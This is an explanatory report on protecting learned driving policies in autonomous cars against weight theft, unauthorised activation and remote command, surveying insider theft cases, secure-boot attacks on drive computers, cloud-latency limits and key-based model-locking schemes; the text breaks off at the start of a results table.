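# Protecting Learned Driving Policies in Autonomous Vehicles against Theft and Unauthorised Control

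## What has to be protected, and from whom

An autonomous car uses sensors, computers and software to drive itself for part or all of a journey. In a growing number of these cars, a trained neural network takes in sensor data and either plans a path or directly controls steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers call this network a learned driving policy. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as the strategy by which an agent infers the best action in its current state. The term also covers the many driving policies that learn by imitating human drivers instead.

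Training sets the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Anyone with the weights and the network's structure has the policy. Both fit in ordinary files, a copy drives as well as the original, and the developer may not notice the copying.

Some policies have separate parts for perception and prediction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls such a driving system "end-to-end" if developers optimise it as a learned whole for a final action, trajectory or plan. The valuable secret may therefore sit in one file or several, and a thief may want only some of them.

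### From camera to wheels

A driving decision is easiest to trace in openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners fit to ordinary cars, because its code is open source. DESOSA's *from vision to architecture* (2020), a student study of the software, describes the steps. One process publishes video frames from the cameras, and a second runs them through the machine-learning model and publishes the output. A control process turns that output and the car's current state into messages, which a small interface device writes to the CAN bus, the internal network that connects the car's control units. The units responsible for steering, brakes and motor then act on those messages.

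*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, a third-party analysis of a later version, reports that the camera and model run at 20 cycles a second and the control loop at 100. At that rate, the model produces a new plan every 50 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 1.5 metres. The car's movement also changes what the cameras record next. A closed-loop test reproduces this effect of earlier actions on later images. Testing the policy on recorded footage can miss small errors that build up over several seconds, because the footage does not change in response to the policy's actions.

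Openpilot's developers publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them. A manufacturer with a proprietary policy has broadly the same chain, with the policy stored and run on a computer in the car called the drive computer. Outsiders partly have to guess how closely any particular commercial car matches this description. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that aspects of its cybersecurity architecture were highly sensitive proprietary information, and other companies also withheld details.

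The weights are in the drive computer's permanent storage while the car is parked and in its working memory while it drives. Encryption can protect them fairly easily in storage, but protecting them in memory is harder because the processor needs usable numbers to compute with.

Encryption also shifts part of the problem to protecting the key, a secret value that the protected model or function needs to work properly. A car that has to start in an underground garage with no signal must carry its key. Designers can put the key in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose contents even the operating system should not be able to read. They can add secure boot, a start-up procedure that checks each piece of software for a valid signature before it runs, which makes it harder to swap in a program that would leak the key.

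A reader's comment under *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post reviewing ways to make models depend on keys, points out that the decrypted weights and the decryption key must at some point both be in the memory of a device that an untrusted person controls. The commenter thought that running the whole model inside a trusted execution environment could reasonably solve this, but advised against relying on one when the opponent is a state.

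An entitlement is a much smaller record that specifies which driving functions a given car may use, and where. It belongs on the backend, meaning the manufacturer's or fleet operator's servers, which exchange data and commands with the car. The car also needs a local copy if its functions are to keep working when the connection is lost. A person who alters that copy may unlock a function without touching the weights or knowing anything about neural networks.

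Designers protecting any of these places need authentication, to establish who or what is requesting access, and authorisation, to decide what that person or machine may do. The requester may present a token, which can be a physical object, a signed digital message or a pattern added to the model's input. A model lock changes the network or its hardware so that the policy is useful only with the right key or token. Revocation cancels a previously valid key, token or entitlement, for example when an owner sells the car or a key leaks. The experiments that *Preventing AI Misuse* reviews used small image datasets, including one of traffic signs, and none involved driving a car, so any implications for driving policies are inferred.

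### Three harms

The first harm is copying. Someone who obtains the weights can study them, retrain them, sell them or build a rival product on them, anywhere and for as long as they like. The direct way to copy a model is to read the file. The same commenter described an indirect way, in which a user trains an equivalent model against the protected one, and doubted only how feasible it was in practice. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list this kind of model extraction among eight types of attack on a car's vision system, alongside data exfiltration, which is simply taking data out of the system. Theft cases and attacks on drive computers show that the threat of copying is real. Copying also cannot be undone, because the developer cannot recall copied weights the way it can cancel a copied key.

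The second harm is running the policy without permission in the car where it is installed, without extracting the weights. A thief may let the stolen vehicle drive itself, or an owner may switch on a function that the entitlement denies, which was the issue in the 2026 Tesla unlocking case. Standard security categories do not cover this harm well. Demontis and colleagues sort attackers' goals into violations of integrity (the agent does something unintended), availability (the agent stops working properly) and privacy (the attacker learns something secret about the system or its training data). A policy that drives competently for a thief has suffered none of these violations, because it works exactly as its developers intended, except that the user is unauthorised. Encrypting the stored weights also does little to prevent this harm, because the drive computer decrypts them at every start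 unless decryption depends on who requests it.

The third harm is commanding the car through its policy from afar. Many policies accept an instruction along with the sensor data, and whoever supplies the instruction chooses where the car goes. A miniature vehicle shows the mechanism at its simplest. The policy in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the form

$$a = \pi_\theta(I, c)$$

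where $I$ is the camera image, $c$ the command, $\theta$ the weights and $a$ the resulting steering and speed. The command takes one of three values: follow the lane, turn left or turn right. An operator holds down a direction on a pad as the vehicle crosses a junction, and the same weights take it along different routes. An intruder in the operator's place would need no copy of the weights and no understanding of them.

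Commands give less control over a full-size car. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes navigation commands as critical inputs, but finds that most earlier models were poorly controllable because they took in those commands in a simple way. Operators of driverless fleets also say that they limit what a remote person can do. Aurora says its trucks do not allow remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. Tesla wrote to Markey that its operators may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less and then drive it at up to 10. Waymo's letter describes a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane, which Waymo says nobody had used outside training.

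These descriptions come from the companies themselves and mostly concern direct control, but advice can also do damage. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' answers, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The operator was authorised, but the case is still evidence against all seven companies' claim that their cars would disregard unsafe guidance. An intruder with an operator's access could exploit the same weakness.

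How much the third harm matters depends on who is in the car. The industry rates automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays in charge and can overrule it. At level 4, the system drives without human intervention inside set areas, and there may be nobody in the front seat.

An attacker who alters road signs to deceive the driving policy neither possesses the policy nor operates it, so this is a different problem from theft or unauthorised control. Gupta and Passerone treat it as an attack on the model's input.

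### Five attackers

How well a protection works depends on how well its designers have described the attacker it is meant to stop. Demontis and colleagues describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the system and their capabilities. For a stored driving policy, most of the knowledge and capability follows from what the attacker holds, physically or digitally, so the table starts with that.

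| Attacker | Holds | Wants | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider at the developer | Unencrypted weights and the code around them; perhaps training data or signing keys | The policy, for a competitor, a buyer or a new employer | Copying |
| Buyer of a salvaged drive computer | The hardware, the stored policy and any keys left inside; unlimited time; no valid account | The weights, or a working unit to fit in another car | Copying, then running without permission |
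| Car thief | A complete car with working sensors, perhaps its door key; limited time before the owner reports the loss | A car that drives, or its parts | Running without permission |
| Owner who wants a forbidden function | A legitimate car, key and account, for years | A function the owner has not paid for, or one not allowed where the car is | Running without permission |
| Remote intruder | No hardware; a network route, perhaps a stolen operator or backend login | To move, stop or divert one car or many | Commanding from afar |

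Protections in the car cannot stop an insider at the developer from stealing the policy. Model locks, secure boot and trusted execution environments all take effect after training, and an engineer who can open the unencrypted weights at work has no reason to attack a drive computer. Ordinary controls on which employees can read which files help against insiders. A model lock might also reduce the risk somewhat if most of the developer's systems hold only the locked policy, though some employees must still handle the unlocked version.

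A salvage buyer is the hardest attacker for the drive computer's designer to defend against, because they can work for months without setting off an alarm and ruin several units while learning how to open one. A key shared across a fleet is therefore a poor choice, since success with one wreck would open every car that uses it. A separate key for each car limits the buyer to one copy of the policy, but one copy is enough if all the cars run the same weights.

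The owner is also hard to defend against because most defences assume that the attacker lacks something other than permission. The owner has a genuine key, which the car correctly authenticates, and can legally open the bonnet. A thief has much of the same access for a much shorter time, and probably cares little about the weights as long as the car moves. A defence that stops the car raises safety questions that disabling a laptop does not.

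The remote intruder starts with the least access but can reach the most vehicles. A salvaged computer gives access to one device, while a backend login that can command one car may be able to command thousands. The types of attacker also overlap in practice, because one can pass on what it has to others. An insider could sell a signing key to an intruder, or a salvage buyer could publish the weights, which would let anyone with suitable hardware use the policy without attacking anything.

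### Why the policy cannot stay on a server

Companies that offer large language models usually protect them by keeping the weights on their own servers. Users send and receive text through a programming interface (an API), and the company can refuse a request or close an account. If a car's driving policy were kept on a server in the same way, the salvage buyer and the thief would not find its weights in the car. *Preventing AI Misuse* calls managed access through APIs the most common protection against misuse but identifies three flaws. Developers may add it as an afterthought once they have trained a model, network delay makes it unsuitable for real-time uses such as self-driving cars, and it no longer protects a model whose weights have leaked, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023.

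The delay argument needs some arithmetic. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, write the distance that a car needs to stop as

$$s_{\text{stop}} = v_0\,(\tau_{\text{nw}} + \tau_{\text{inf}}) + \frac{v_0^2}{2a}$$

where $v_0$ is the speed, $\tau_{\text{nw}}$ the round trip over the network, $\tau_{\text{inf}}$ the time the model takes to compute and $a$ the deceleration. At 30 metres a second, about 108 kilometres an hour, a round trip of 100 milliseconds adds 30 × 0.1 = 3 metres before the brakes begin to act. With a firm deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared the braking itself takes 60 metres. Three metres can decide whether a car hits a pedestrian, but set against 60 they do not settle the matter, particularly as a computer in the car needs time to think too.

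Sharma and colleagues tested that trade-off in simulated emergency braking. They compared an object detector on a chip that would fit in a car with a larger detector on a server, adding network delays they had measured to a data centre in the Los Angeles area. The onboard detector took 95 milliseconds per image. The server took 29, plus a median round trip of 22, and detected obstacles almost 20 metres earlier, partly because its larger model was more accurate. But when round trips took 55 to 65 milliseconds, the server version braked at about the same distances as the onboard one, and a fast truck braked too late to stay out of the unsafe zone. In the worst one per cent of delays, trucks that relied on the server were unsafe even at 40 miles an hour. The experiment tested an obstacle detector rather than a complete driving policy, and the connection never dropped.

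Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, modelled the whole loop for New York City, from camera exposure through upload, computation and download to the command on the CAN bus. They allowed 100 milliseconds for anything that steers the car in the present moment. Compact driving policies can meet this limit. They need under 20 milliseconds for sensing, local processing, computing (about 1 millisecond on a 2025 server chip) and the final command (3 milliseconds), provided the car does the first stage of image processing itself. That leaves most of the budget for the network. The largest models, which reason in language before they act, are too slow, with fixed delays alone of 132 to 164 milliseconds on the same chip. Parsa, Han and Choi project that these delays will fall below 100 milliseconds only in 2027.

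Even when the average decision arrives in time, late ones still matter. Parsa and colleagues required that no more than one decision in 100,000 arrive late. At their planning rate of ten decisions a second, a car at that limit would miss one roughly every 2.8 hours of driving. A missed decision need not cause a crash, since the next follows a tenth of a second later, but something other than the server has to make sure the car behaves sensibly in between.

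Limited network capacity is a further obstacle. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024), which argues for cloud help for autonomous cars, puts the data that such a car processes at more than 8 gigabits a second, compared with a 5G uplink target of 100 megabits. Compression closes much of that gap. Parsa and colleagues assume 100 megabits a second for compressed camera and lidar data, or 25 if the car uploads only the features that its first processing stage extracts. But cars have to share the network. In their New York model, with 45 per cent of self-driving cars on the move at once, 5G could carry the 100-megabit stream for only about 2 per cent of the city's vehicles, and the 25-megabit stream for about 9 per cent.

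Poor coverage is the hardest of these problems to solve, because faster chips do not help. A car travelling at 30 metres a second takes 33 seconds to pass through a one-kilometre tunnel. If its policy runs on a server and the signal fails inside the tunnel, the car misses about 330 decisions. None of the nine delay terms in Parsa and colleagues' model represents a lost connection.

Fleet operators also keep the driving policy on board. Waymo says that its onboard system does all real-time driving and that remote staff only answer requests for advice. It gives the median one-way delay to those staff as about 150 milliseconds in the United States and 250 from abroad. If the return leg takes as long, a car at 30 metres a second travels 9 metres in the first case and 15 in the second, not counting the time staff take to respond. Across the companies that gave figures, the Office of Senator Edward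 J. Markey found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. When the link fails, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. This minimal risk manoeuvre, in which an automated car brings itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue, requires a working policy on board.

A manufacturer could still keep its most valuable model on a server and put a simpler one in the car, and the engineering case for doing so is improving. Parsa and colleagues allow 300 milliseconds for slower planning, provided that a fast controller in the car can take over, and the cloud system in *Managing Bandwidth* also improves on local computing without replacing it. Parsa and colleagues priced the hardware and network capacity for this arrangement but did not consider theft. A salvage buyer would get a less valuable model from the car. The arrangement would protect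 less against the thief and the owner, who want a car that drives. The simpler model has to be good enough to keep the vehicle safe in traffic when the server does not respond, and it is stored, with its key, on the computer that they can reach.

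## Keeping the stored policy secret

Engineers train, test and package a driving policy on the developer's computers, where they usually need the weights unencrypted. The developer can limit and log access to the files there. The manufacturer then encrypts the policy, ties the decryption key to a chip in the car and uses secure boot to stop that chip from running unauthorised software. When the car starts, the drive computer decrypts the weights, in some designs only inside isolated hardware. Some people can still see the policy despite these measures, and the developer's staff can see the most.

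### Theft by insiders

The industry's best-known theft happened at Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked there since 2009, downloaded project files onto his own laptop as he prepared to leave in 2016. NDTV puts the total at more than 14,000 files, including development schedules and product designs. Levandowski later briefly led Uber's self-driving unit. Google and Waymo accused Uber of using stolen secrets to speed up its own work, and Uber settled in company stock. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, that count concerned a single document tracking the project's progress. President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of the sentence.

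Prosecutors said that thousands of the files came from a password-protected server. A password does little against someone whose job includes using it.

Access logs are more useful, though often only after data has been taken. Apple had told as many as 5,000 employees about its secret car project, and about 2,700 of them could reach sensitive data, according to Foley's *USA v. Wang*, a law firm's account of a criminal case. One of them, Weibao Wang, left in April 2018, four months after secretly accepting a job with a competitor based in China. Apple reviewed its logs in May and found that he had opened large volumes of confidential data just before leaving. Prosecutors accuse him of taking the "entire autonomy source code" and a "behavior planner", according to Hope's *Ex-Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Self-Driving Technology* (2023). A behaviour planner chooses what the car does next,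 so this case is the closest of these to the theft of a driving policy.

Valeo, a French parts supplier, says that one of its engineers, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, downloaded the whole source code of its parking and driving assistance systems in early 2021, the year he moved to Nvidia. It found out by accident in 2022, when he shared his screen during a video call and his former colleagues recognised their code, Fortune (2023) reported. A German court convicted him of trade secret theft. Nvidia dismissed him and tried to reverse his changes to its software, but Valeo argued that the clean-up was incomplete. In August 2025 a US federal judge left the dispute over several of the secrets for trial and ruled for Nvidia on three others, according to Midpage's summary, *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). The companies settled that December on undisclosed terms, a month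 before the trial date, Bloomberg Law reported in *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). If the engineer had taken model weights instead, Valeo might never have had a case, because people can't recognise weights on a screen and a rival can change them by retraining.

Recent cases outside the car industry show more about how well the controls work. According to Thubron, in *Intel sues former engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files labeled "top secret"*, Intel claims that its systems stopped a departing engineer from copying a file to an external drive in July 2025. Days later he moved 18,000 files to a network storage device. Intel detected that transfer but has not been able to find him.

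Google acted faster in a case that led to an indictment in February 2026. Its monitoring detected an engineer moving files, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She and her husband then allegedly spent months photographing screens that showed confidential material, some of it from files they had already copied. The indictment concerns secrets about processor security, cryptography and other technologies, according to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*.

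A log can also record the wrong person. Another Google engineer, Linwei Ding, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI to a personal cloud account over about a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the evidence. Prosecutors alleged that he asked a former intern to swipe Ding's badge at the office while Ding was elsewhere, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that a judge acquitted him of espionage in August 2026 but upheld his conviction for trade secret theft.

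Published accounts of these cases list source code, designs and documents, but no trained weights. That may only be because the three car cases date from 2016, 2018 and 2021, when cars relied less on learned driving policies. Weights are easy to carry, since a policy with 100 million of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes and fits on a memory stick. Photographing them is much harder, because at 2,000 numbers to a screen it would take 50,000 pictures. Blocking bulk transfers should therefore protect weights better than it protects a design document, which a person can read and remember.

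Few engineers need a personal copy of the weights. They can start training runs and tests on shared servers and see only the results. Google does its most sensitive engineering in rooms where it bans outside computers and phones, and it restricts where employees' badges work, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*. If a developer applied such rules to its driving policy, the people who run the servers and those who prepare each release for the cars would still have access to the weights.

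### Protection inside the car

Encryption protects the released policy from someone who intercepts the download or removes the memory chips from a wrecked car. Car makers have not always used it. *Glitching AP4*, a talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on the fourth generation of Tesla's drive computer, lists unencrypted storage for older generations and encrypted storage for newer ones. A salvage buyer can read unencrypted storage without a key, unless the manufacturer has encrypted individual files.

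Manufacturers can burn a secret number into each processor during production, which avoids storing the key beside the encrypted file, where a thief could copy both. The processor calculates the key from this secret and a second, stored value, and a well-designed chip prevents software from reading the secret itself. If the buyer moves the memory chips to another computer, that computer calculates a different key and the data stays unreadable. But the original processor will still decrypt the data for any trusted program, so the buyer's next aim is to run their own program on it.

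Secure boot is meant to stop a car from running altered software. The first program to run sits in memory that nobody can alter after production. It checks the signature on the second program before starting it, the second checks the third, and so on up to the operating system and the driving software. The manufacturer signs each program with a private key that stays on its premises. The car needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them, so a salvage buyer gains nothing by extracting it. However, an insider who steals the private key can make any car in the fleet accept altered software. Another weakness is that the manufacturer cannot fix a mistake in the first program after production.

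Researchers have broken secure boot on several chips. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) studied the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip found in earlier Tesla Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. By disturbing the chip's power supply, they gained the highest level of control over it and obtained its protected first start-up program, along with keys that decrypt later start-up stages. Nvidia reproduced the result and told them that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

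Bittner and colleagues worked on a developer kit, which holds no driving policy. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a later talk at the 2025 congress of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, described an unpatchable flaw in the permanent start-up code of every Tegra X2. The speaker claimed that the attack also works on a real product, Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. The talk's abstract contains no claim about weights.

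For the next generation, Hardware 3, Tesla designed its own chip. In December 2023 three doctoral students at TU Berlin reported that they had defeated its secure boot and taken full control of the operating system. According to their abstract on the Chaos Computer Club's website, they could extract code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including one unique to that computer, which it uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. They did not claim to have recovered the weights. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) adds that encryption kept part of the data out of reach, but does not identify which part, so it may or may not have included the weights.

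The students bought their circuit board from a local scrap dealer and their tools cost a few hundred euros, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, so they were in almost exactly the same position as the salvage buyer. The work still took them months. Keysight thought that any professional hardware laboratory could do the same, though it has an interest in saying this because it sells equipment for such tests.

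Someone with full control of the operating system can usually read the computer's working memory, including any weights decrypted there at start-up. According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, Tesla's fourth-generation computer, Hardware 4, defends against this by downloading the weights in encrypted form and decrypting them only in protected memory belonging to the neural-network processor. The decrypted weights never leave that memory, so the operating system should handle only encrypted ones. Of the production-car systems described in published work, this one comes closest to running a driving policy in a trusted execution environment.

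Kühnapfel and colleagues also broke Hardware 4's secure boot. They found no new countermeasures against the kind of attack that had worked on Hardware 3. They list the key that encrypts the weights, which had passed through a helper processor's memory, among the things an attacker can extract. The chip's root key seemed to be safe. They advise designers to handle keys in dedicated hardware slots wherever possible, so that the chip can use a key without exposing it to software. They do not report having decrypted any weights, but they conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's software and "especially weights". Someone with both the key and the encrypted download should not need access to the protected memory to obtain the weights.

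A trusted execution environment can keep data secret only while the data is inside it, but a driving policy's key has to come in from outside and its decisions have to go out to the car. The processor's physical emissions can also reveal the policy's weights. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights this way from small Nvidia processors of a kind built for cars, drones and similar devices. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) treats the result as a warning about commercial chips in general. Nvidia responded by recommending preventing physical access, which a manufacturer cannot do once it has sold the car.

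### One key for the fleet or one for each car

The damage from an extracted key depends on how many cars share it and what the key is for.

| Purpose of the extracted key | If every car has the same key | If each car has its own key |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the stored policy | It opens every car's copy, and later versions until the manufacturer changes the key | It opens one car's copy, which is the whole policy if all cars run the same weights |
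| Proving the car's identity to the backend | The attacker can pose as any car, and cancelling the key cuts off the fleet | The attacker can pose as one car, and the backend can cancel that key alone |
| Checking software signatures | Nothing, because the key is public and cannot sign | Nothing, for the same reason |

On the Tegra X2 chip, all of a manufacturer's products can share one key. Bittner and colleagues concluded from an Nvidia patent and other technical files that the chip has room for 63 such keys, one for each company that builds products with it. A company uses its key to encrypt the secrets it sends to the factory, so that factory staff cannot read them. The keys cannot be changed after production, so if one leaked, the company could replace it only by replacing the hardware in every product it had built on the chip.

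By contrast, the identity key that the Berlin students took from Hardware 3 belonged to a single computer, so someone holding it could presumably pose only as that computer. Even a single identity can be useful. The students had earlier broken into Tesla's infotainment computer in a way that could let someone clone a car's identity, which would help independent repairers but also let owners unlock functions they had not paid for. Tesla quickly fixed the problem, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* (Halfacree, 2024).

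The usual way to give each car its own key is to encrypt the policy once, with a file key, and then encrypt only that small key separately for each car. For a fleet of 100,000 cars and a 32-byte file key, the part that differs between cars totals about 3.2 megabytes. Encrypting a 200-megabyte policy separately for each car would produce 20 terabytes of files for every update. Hardware 4 follows at least part of this pattern, since Tesla's servers send each computer the weight key in a form that the computer has to decrypt with its own key. Kühnapfel and colleagues do not say whether all cars receive the same weight key.

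A salvage buyer who has opened one car already has the current version of the policy, so giving each car a separate key does little to protect that version. Separate keys do help protect the next one, because if the manufacturer knows which car the buyer opened, it can encrypt the new version with a new file key and withhold that key from the wrecked car. With a permanent fleet-wide key, the buyer could go on decrypting every update, probably for as long as the manufacturer supported that generation of computer.

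Separate keys also force an attacker to repeat the work on each car, though the same method applies and the second computer usually takes less time to break into than the first. To limit the damage from a version already stolen, the manufacturer would have to make the weights of little use outside the car they came from, either by giving different cars different weights or by building a lock into the network.

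## Locking the weights with a key

A lock built into a driving policy's weights leaves some of them wrong until someone supplies the key, so a stolen copy loads and runs but its output is useless. The lock has no separate licence check to bypass, unlike much ordinary software, where anyone who gets past the check has the whole program.

The early designs, from 2020 and 2021, differ mainly in how many weights they alter and whether they need a special chip. Their inventors tested them on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes.

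### Encrypting every weight

The most thorough approach comes from Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, who encrypt each weight of a finished network separately. The developer chooses one master key. A key schedule, which is a fixed procedure for deriving many keys from one, then produces a different key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$. The locked weight is

$$w_i' = S[\,w_i \oplus k_i\,]$$

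where $w_i$ is the weight in binary. The operation $\oplus$, called exclusive or, flips each bit of the weight wherever the key has a 1. $S$ is a substitution table that swaps the result for another value. Unlocking reverses the two steps:

$$w_i = S^{-1}[\,w_i'\,] \oplus k_i$$

Alam and colleagues took the table and the key schedule from AES, a widely used encryption standard. Suppose one byte of a weight is 83 and the matching key byte is 15. Their exclusive or is 92, which the AES table replaces with 74. Unlocking the weight reverses the table to get 92, and the exclusive or with the right key byte then restores 83. A wrong key byte of 240 gives 172 instead. An error like that in the part of a weight that sets its size can make a small number enormous.

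They locked three small networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs and have between 86,166 and 1,250,858 weights. The right key left accuracy unchanged. With 100 randomly chosen wrong keys, the networks did no better on average than guessing.

The network uses the key to decrypt its weights for every image, so a complete unlocked copy never stays in memory. On an ordinary server processor, Alam and colleagues measured little delay from this for the two smaller networks and a longer delay for the third. They expect dedicated hardware to be much faster. Driving would require that speed, because a policy with 100 million weights that runs 20 times a second would need 2 billion weight decryptions a second. A manufacturer could decrypt the weights once, when the car starts, but that would leave them exposed in working memory.

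The master key is stored in a security chip, and the scheme assumes that an attacker cannot extract it. If an attacker does extract the key, the lock gives no protection.

### Spoiling a few dozen weights

A lock can do as much damage with far fewer changes, because a network's answers depend heavily on a small number of its weights. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) finds those weights with the same mathematics used in training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, $L$, which measures the network's errors, but *AdvParams* adjusts them to increase it.

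They begin with 300 labelled images and a few layers of the network. Within one layer, they pick the weight $w$ for which a small change would alter the loss most, and add

$$\eta = \theta \times \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right) \times (\max W - \min W)$$

where $W$ is the set of weights in the layer and $\theta$ is 0.07. The sign makes sure that the change pushes the loss up. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, each step moves the chosen weight by 0.07 × 2 = 0.14. They then recalculate and choose again, sometimes picking the same weight, until the loss passes a set threshold. A limit keeps every altered weight inside the layer's normal range so that it does not stand out. The key is a list of the altered positions and the amounts added, and subtracting those amounts restores the original.

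One of their three tests used German traffic signs. The network had 23,398,080 weights, and changing 48 of them cut its accuracy from 94.85 to 6.94 per cent. Altering only the first layer cut accuracy to 12.64 per cent, while altering any other single layer made hardly any difference. The other two networks sorted clothing and small photographs into ten classes each. After 23 changes to the first and 47 to the second, their accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to between 10 and 11 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

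The traffic-sign key is 384 bytes long if each entry takes eight bytes. A drive computer could apply it almost instantly at start-up, but the restored policy would then stay in memory. A thief with only the locked file still has all but 48 of the original weights, and retraining recovered part of the accuracy in Xue and colleagues' experiments.

The method would work with any loss, including the distance between a policy's planned path and the path a human driver took. But the sign experiment used a classifier that labels one picture at a time, with one right answer for each, so it doesn't show how a driving policy would behave with a few dozen spoiled weights. The policy might steer wildly, or it might drive well on straight roads and fail at junctions.

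### Putting the key into the chip's arithmetic

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, put the key in the processor, so that the developer can publish the locked weights openly. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In their scheme, the chip then flips the sign of the sum for certain neurons, depending on a secret key bit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

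$$z = (-1)^{K}(A x + b), \qquad K \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $x$ is the neuron's inputs, $A$ its weights, $b$ a constant that training also sets, and $K$ the key bit.

A neuron with weights 2 and −1, inputs 1 and 1, and $b = 0$ has a sum of 2 − 1 = 1. Many networks pass this sum through a rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the neuron's output is 1. If the chip flips the sign, the sum becomes −1 and the output is 0, so the next layer receives a wrong input.

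The developer trains the network with the key bits in place, so the weights adapt to them. For a neuron with a key bit of 1, training could produce weights of −2 and 1 instead. Their sum is −1, which an authorised chip flips back to 1. An ordinary chip leaves it at −1, and the rectifier outputs 0. Chakraborty and colleagues report that running their locked networks without the key cut accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 per cent, depending on the network and the images.

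*Older and Wiser* (2024) describes this approach as a modification to the circuits that multiply and add, which only the chip's designer can make. Tesla could do this because it designs its own drive computer chip, but a company that buys processors would have to persuade its supplier. The developer must also know the key during training, as *RBNN* (2021) notes, so giving each car its own key would require preparing a matching set of weights for each car. The key may not stay secret either, since Li and colleagues recovered correct keys from large locked networks and concluded that this whole family of locks is insecure.

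Researchers have since varied what the key does. *LLA* (2025) locks transformers, the type of network behind large language models, by shuffling the outputs of selected neurons within one block. The correct key restores their order. The selected neurons have an unusually strong influence on the result, much like the weights Xue and colleagues choose. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) returns to flipped signs, for networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. It uses secret bits to transform the weights of an existing network, and the chip undoes the effect on the output. The paper proves that the answers stay the same for every input.

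The secret bits in that design come from a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Small manufacturing differences make every chip respond slightly differently to the same electrical test, and a PUF uses those responses as a key that doesn't have to be stored. In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) use a PUF to tie a network to a single machine, with an industrial robot arm as their example. They combine selected weights with the chip's responses using exclusive or, and the same chip later reverses the operation. In a car, this would make a policy copied from one drive computer fail on another, even if both computers were the same model.

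It would also complicate repairs. When the chip fails, the manufacturer has to lock the original policy again for the replacement, which a local garage could not do alone. Dorfmeister and colleagues simulated the PUF in software and considered only a thief who has the file. They left protection against someone watching the network run for future work, since the correct weights have to be available whenever the processor uses them.

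They also chose to make copies inaccurate instead of stopping them from running, partly because a thief may not notice that a lock exists. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) calls this soft locking, as opposed to hard locking, which prevents the model from running on the wrong hardware. A soft lock may suit a factory's quality inspection system, but it could be dangerous in a car, because a slightly inaccurate policy may pass a short test drive and later steer the car out of its lane on a wet bend.

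### How an update can undo a lock

The locks described so far are designed for a finished network. Driving policies are rarely finished, because manufacturers collect difficult cases from the road, train on them and send cars a new version. Engineers usually make the new version by fine-tuning, which means training the existing network further instead of starting again.

Fine-tuning a locked network can accidentally remove the lock. Spoiled weights cause large errors, which training reduces by moving those weights towards useful values or adjusting others to compensate. The resulting network may work without any key.

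Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, measured how fine-tuning affects locked networks. They trained a large image classifier on handwritten digits and locked it separately with the method of Xue and colleagues and two newer locks, NNSplitter, which removes a small secret block of weights, and CoreLocker, which disables influential channels in the network. Before fine-tuning, all three locks held accuracy without the key to about 10 per cent. They then fine-tuned the locked networks on other images and tested them with and without the key. The last row of the table shows their own lock, AdaLoc.

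| Lock | Clothing, with key / without | Photographs in 10 classes, with / without | Photographs in 100 classes, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
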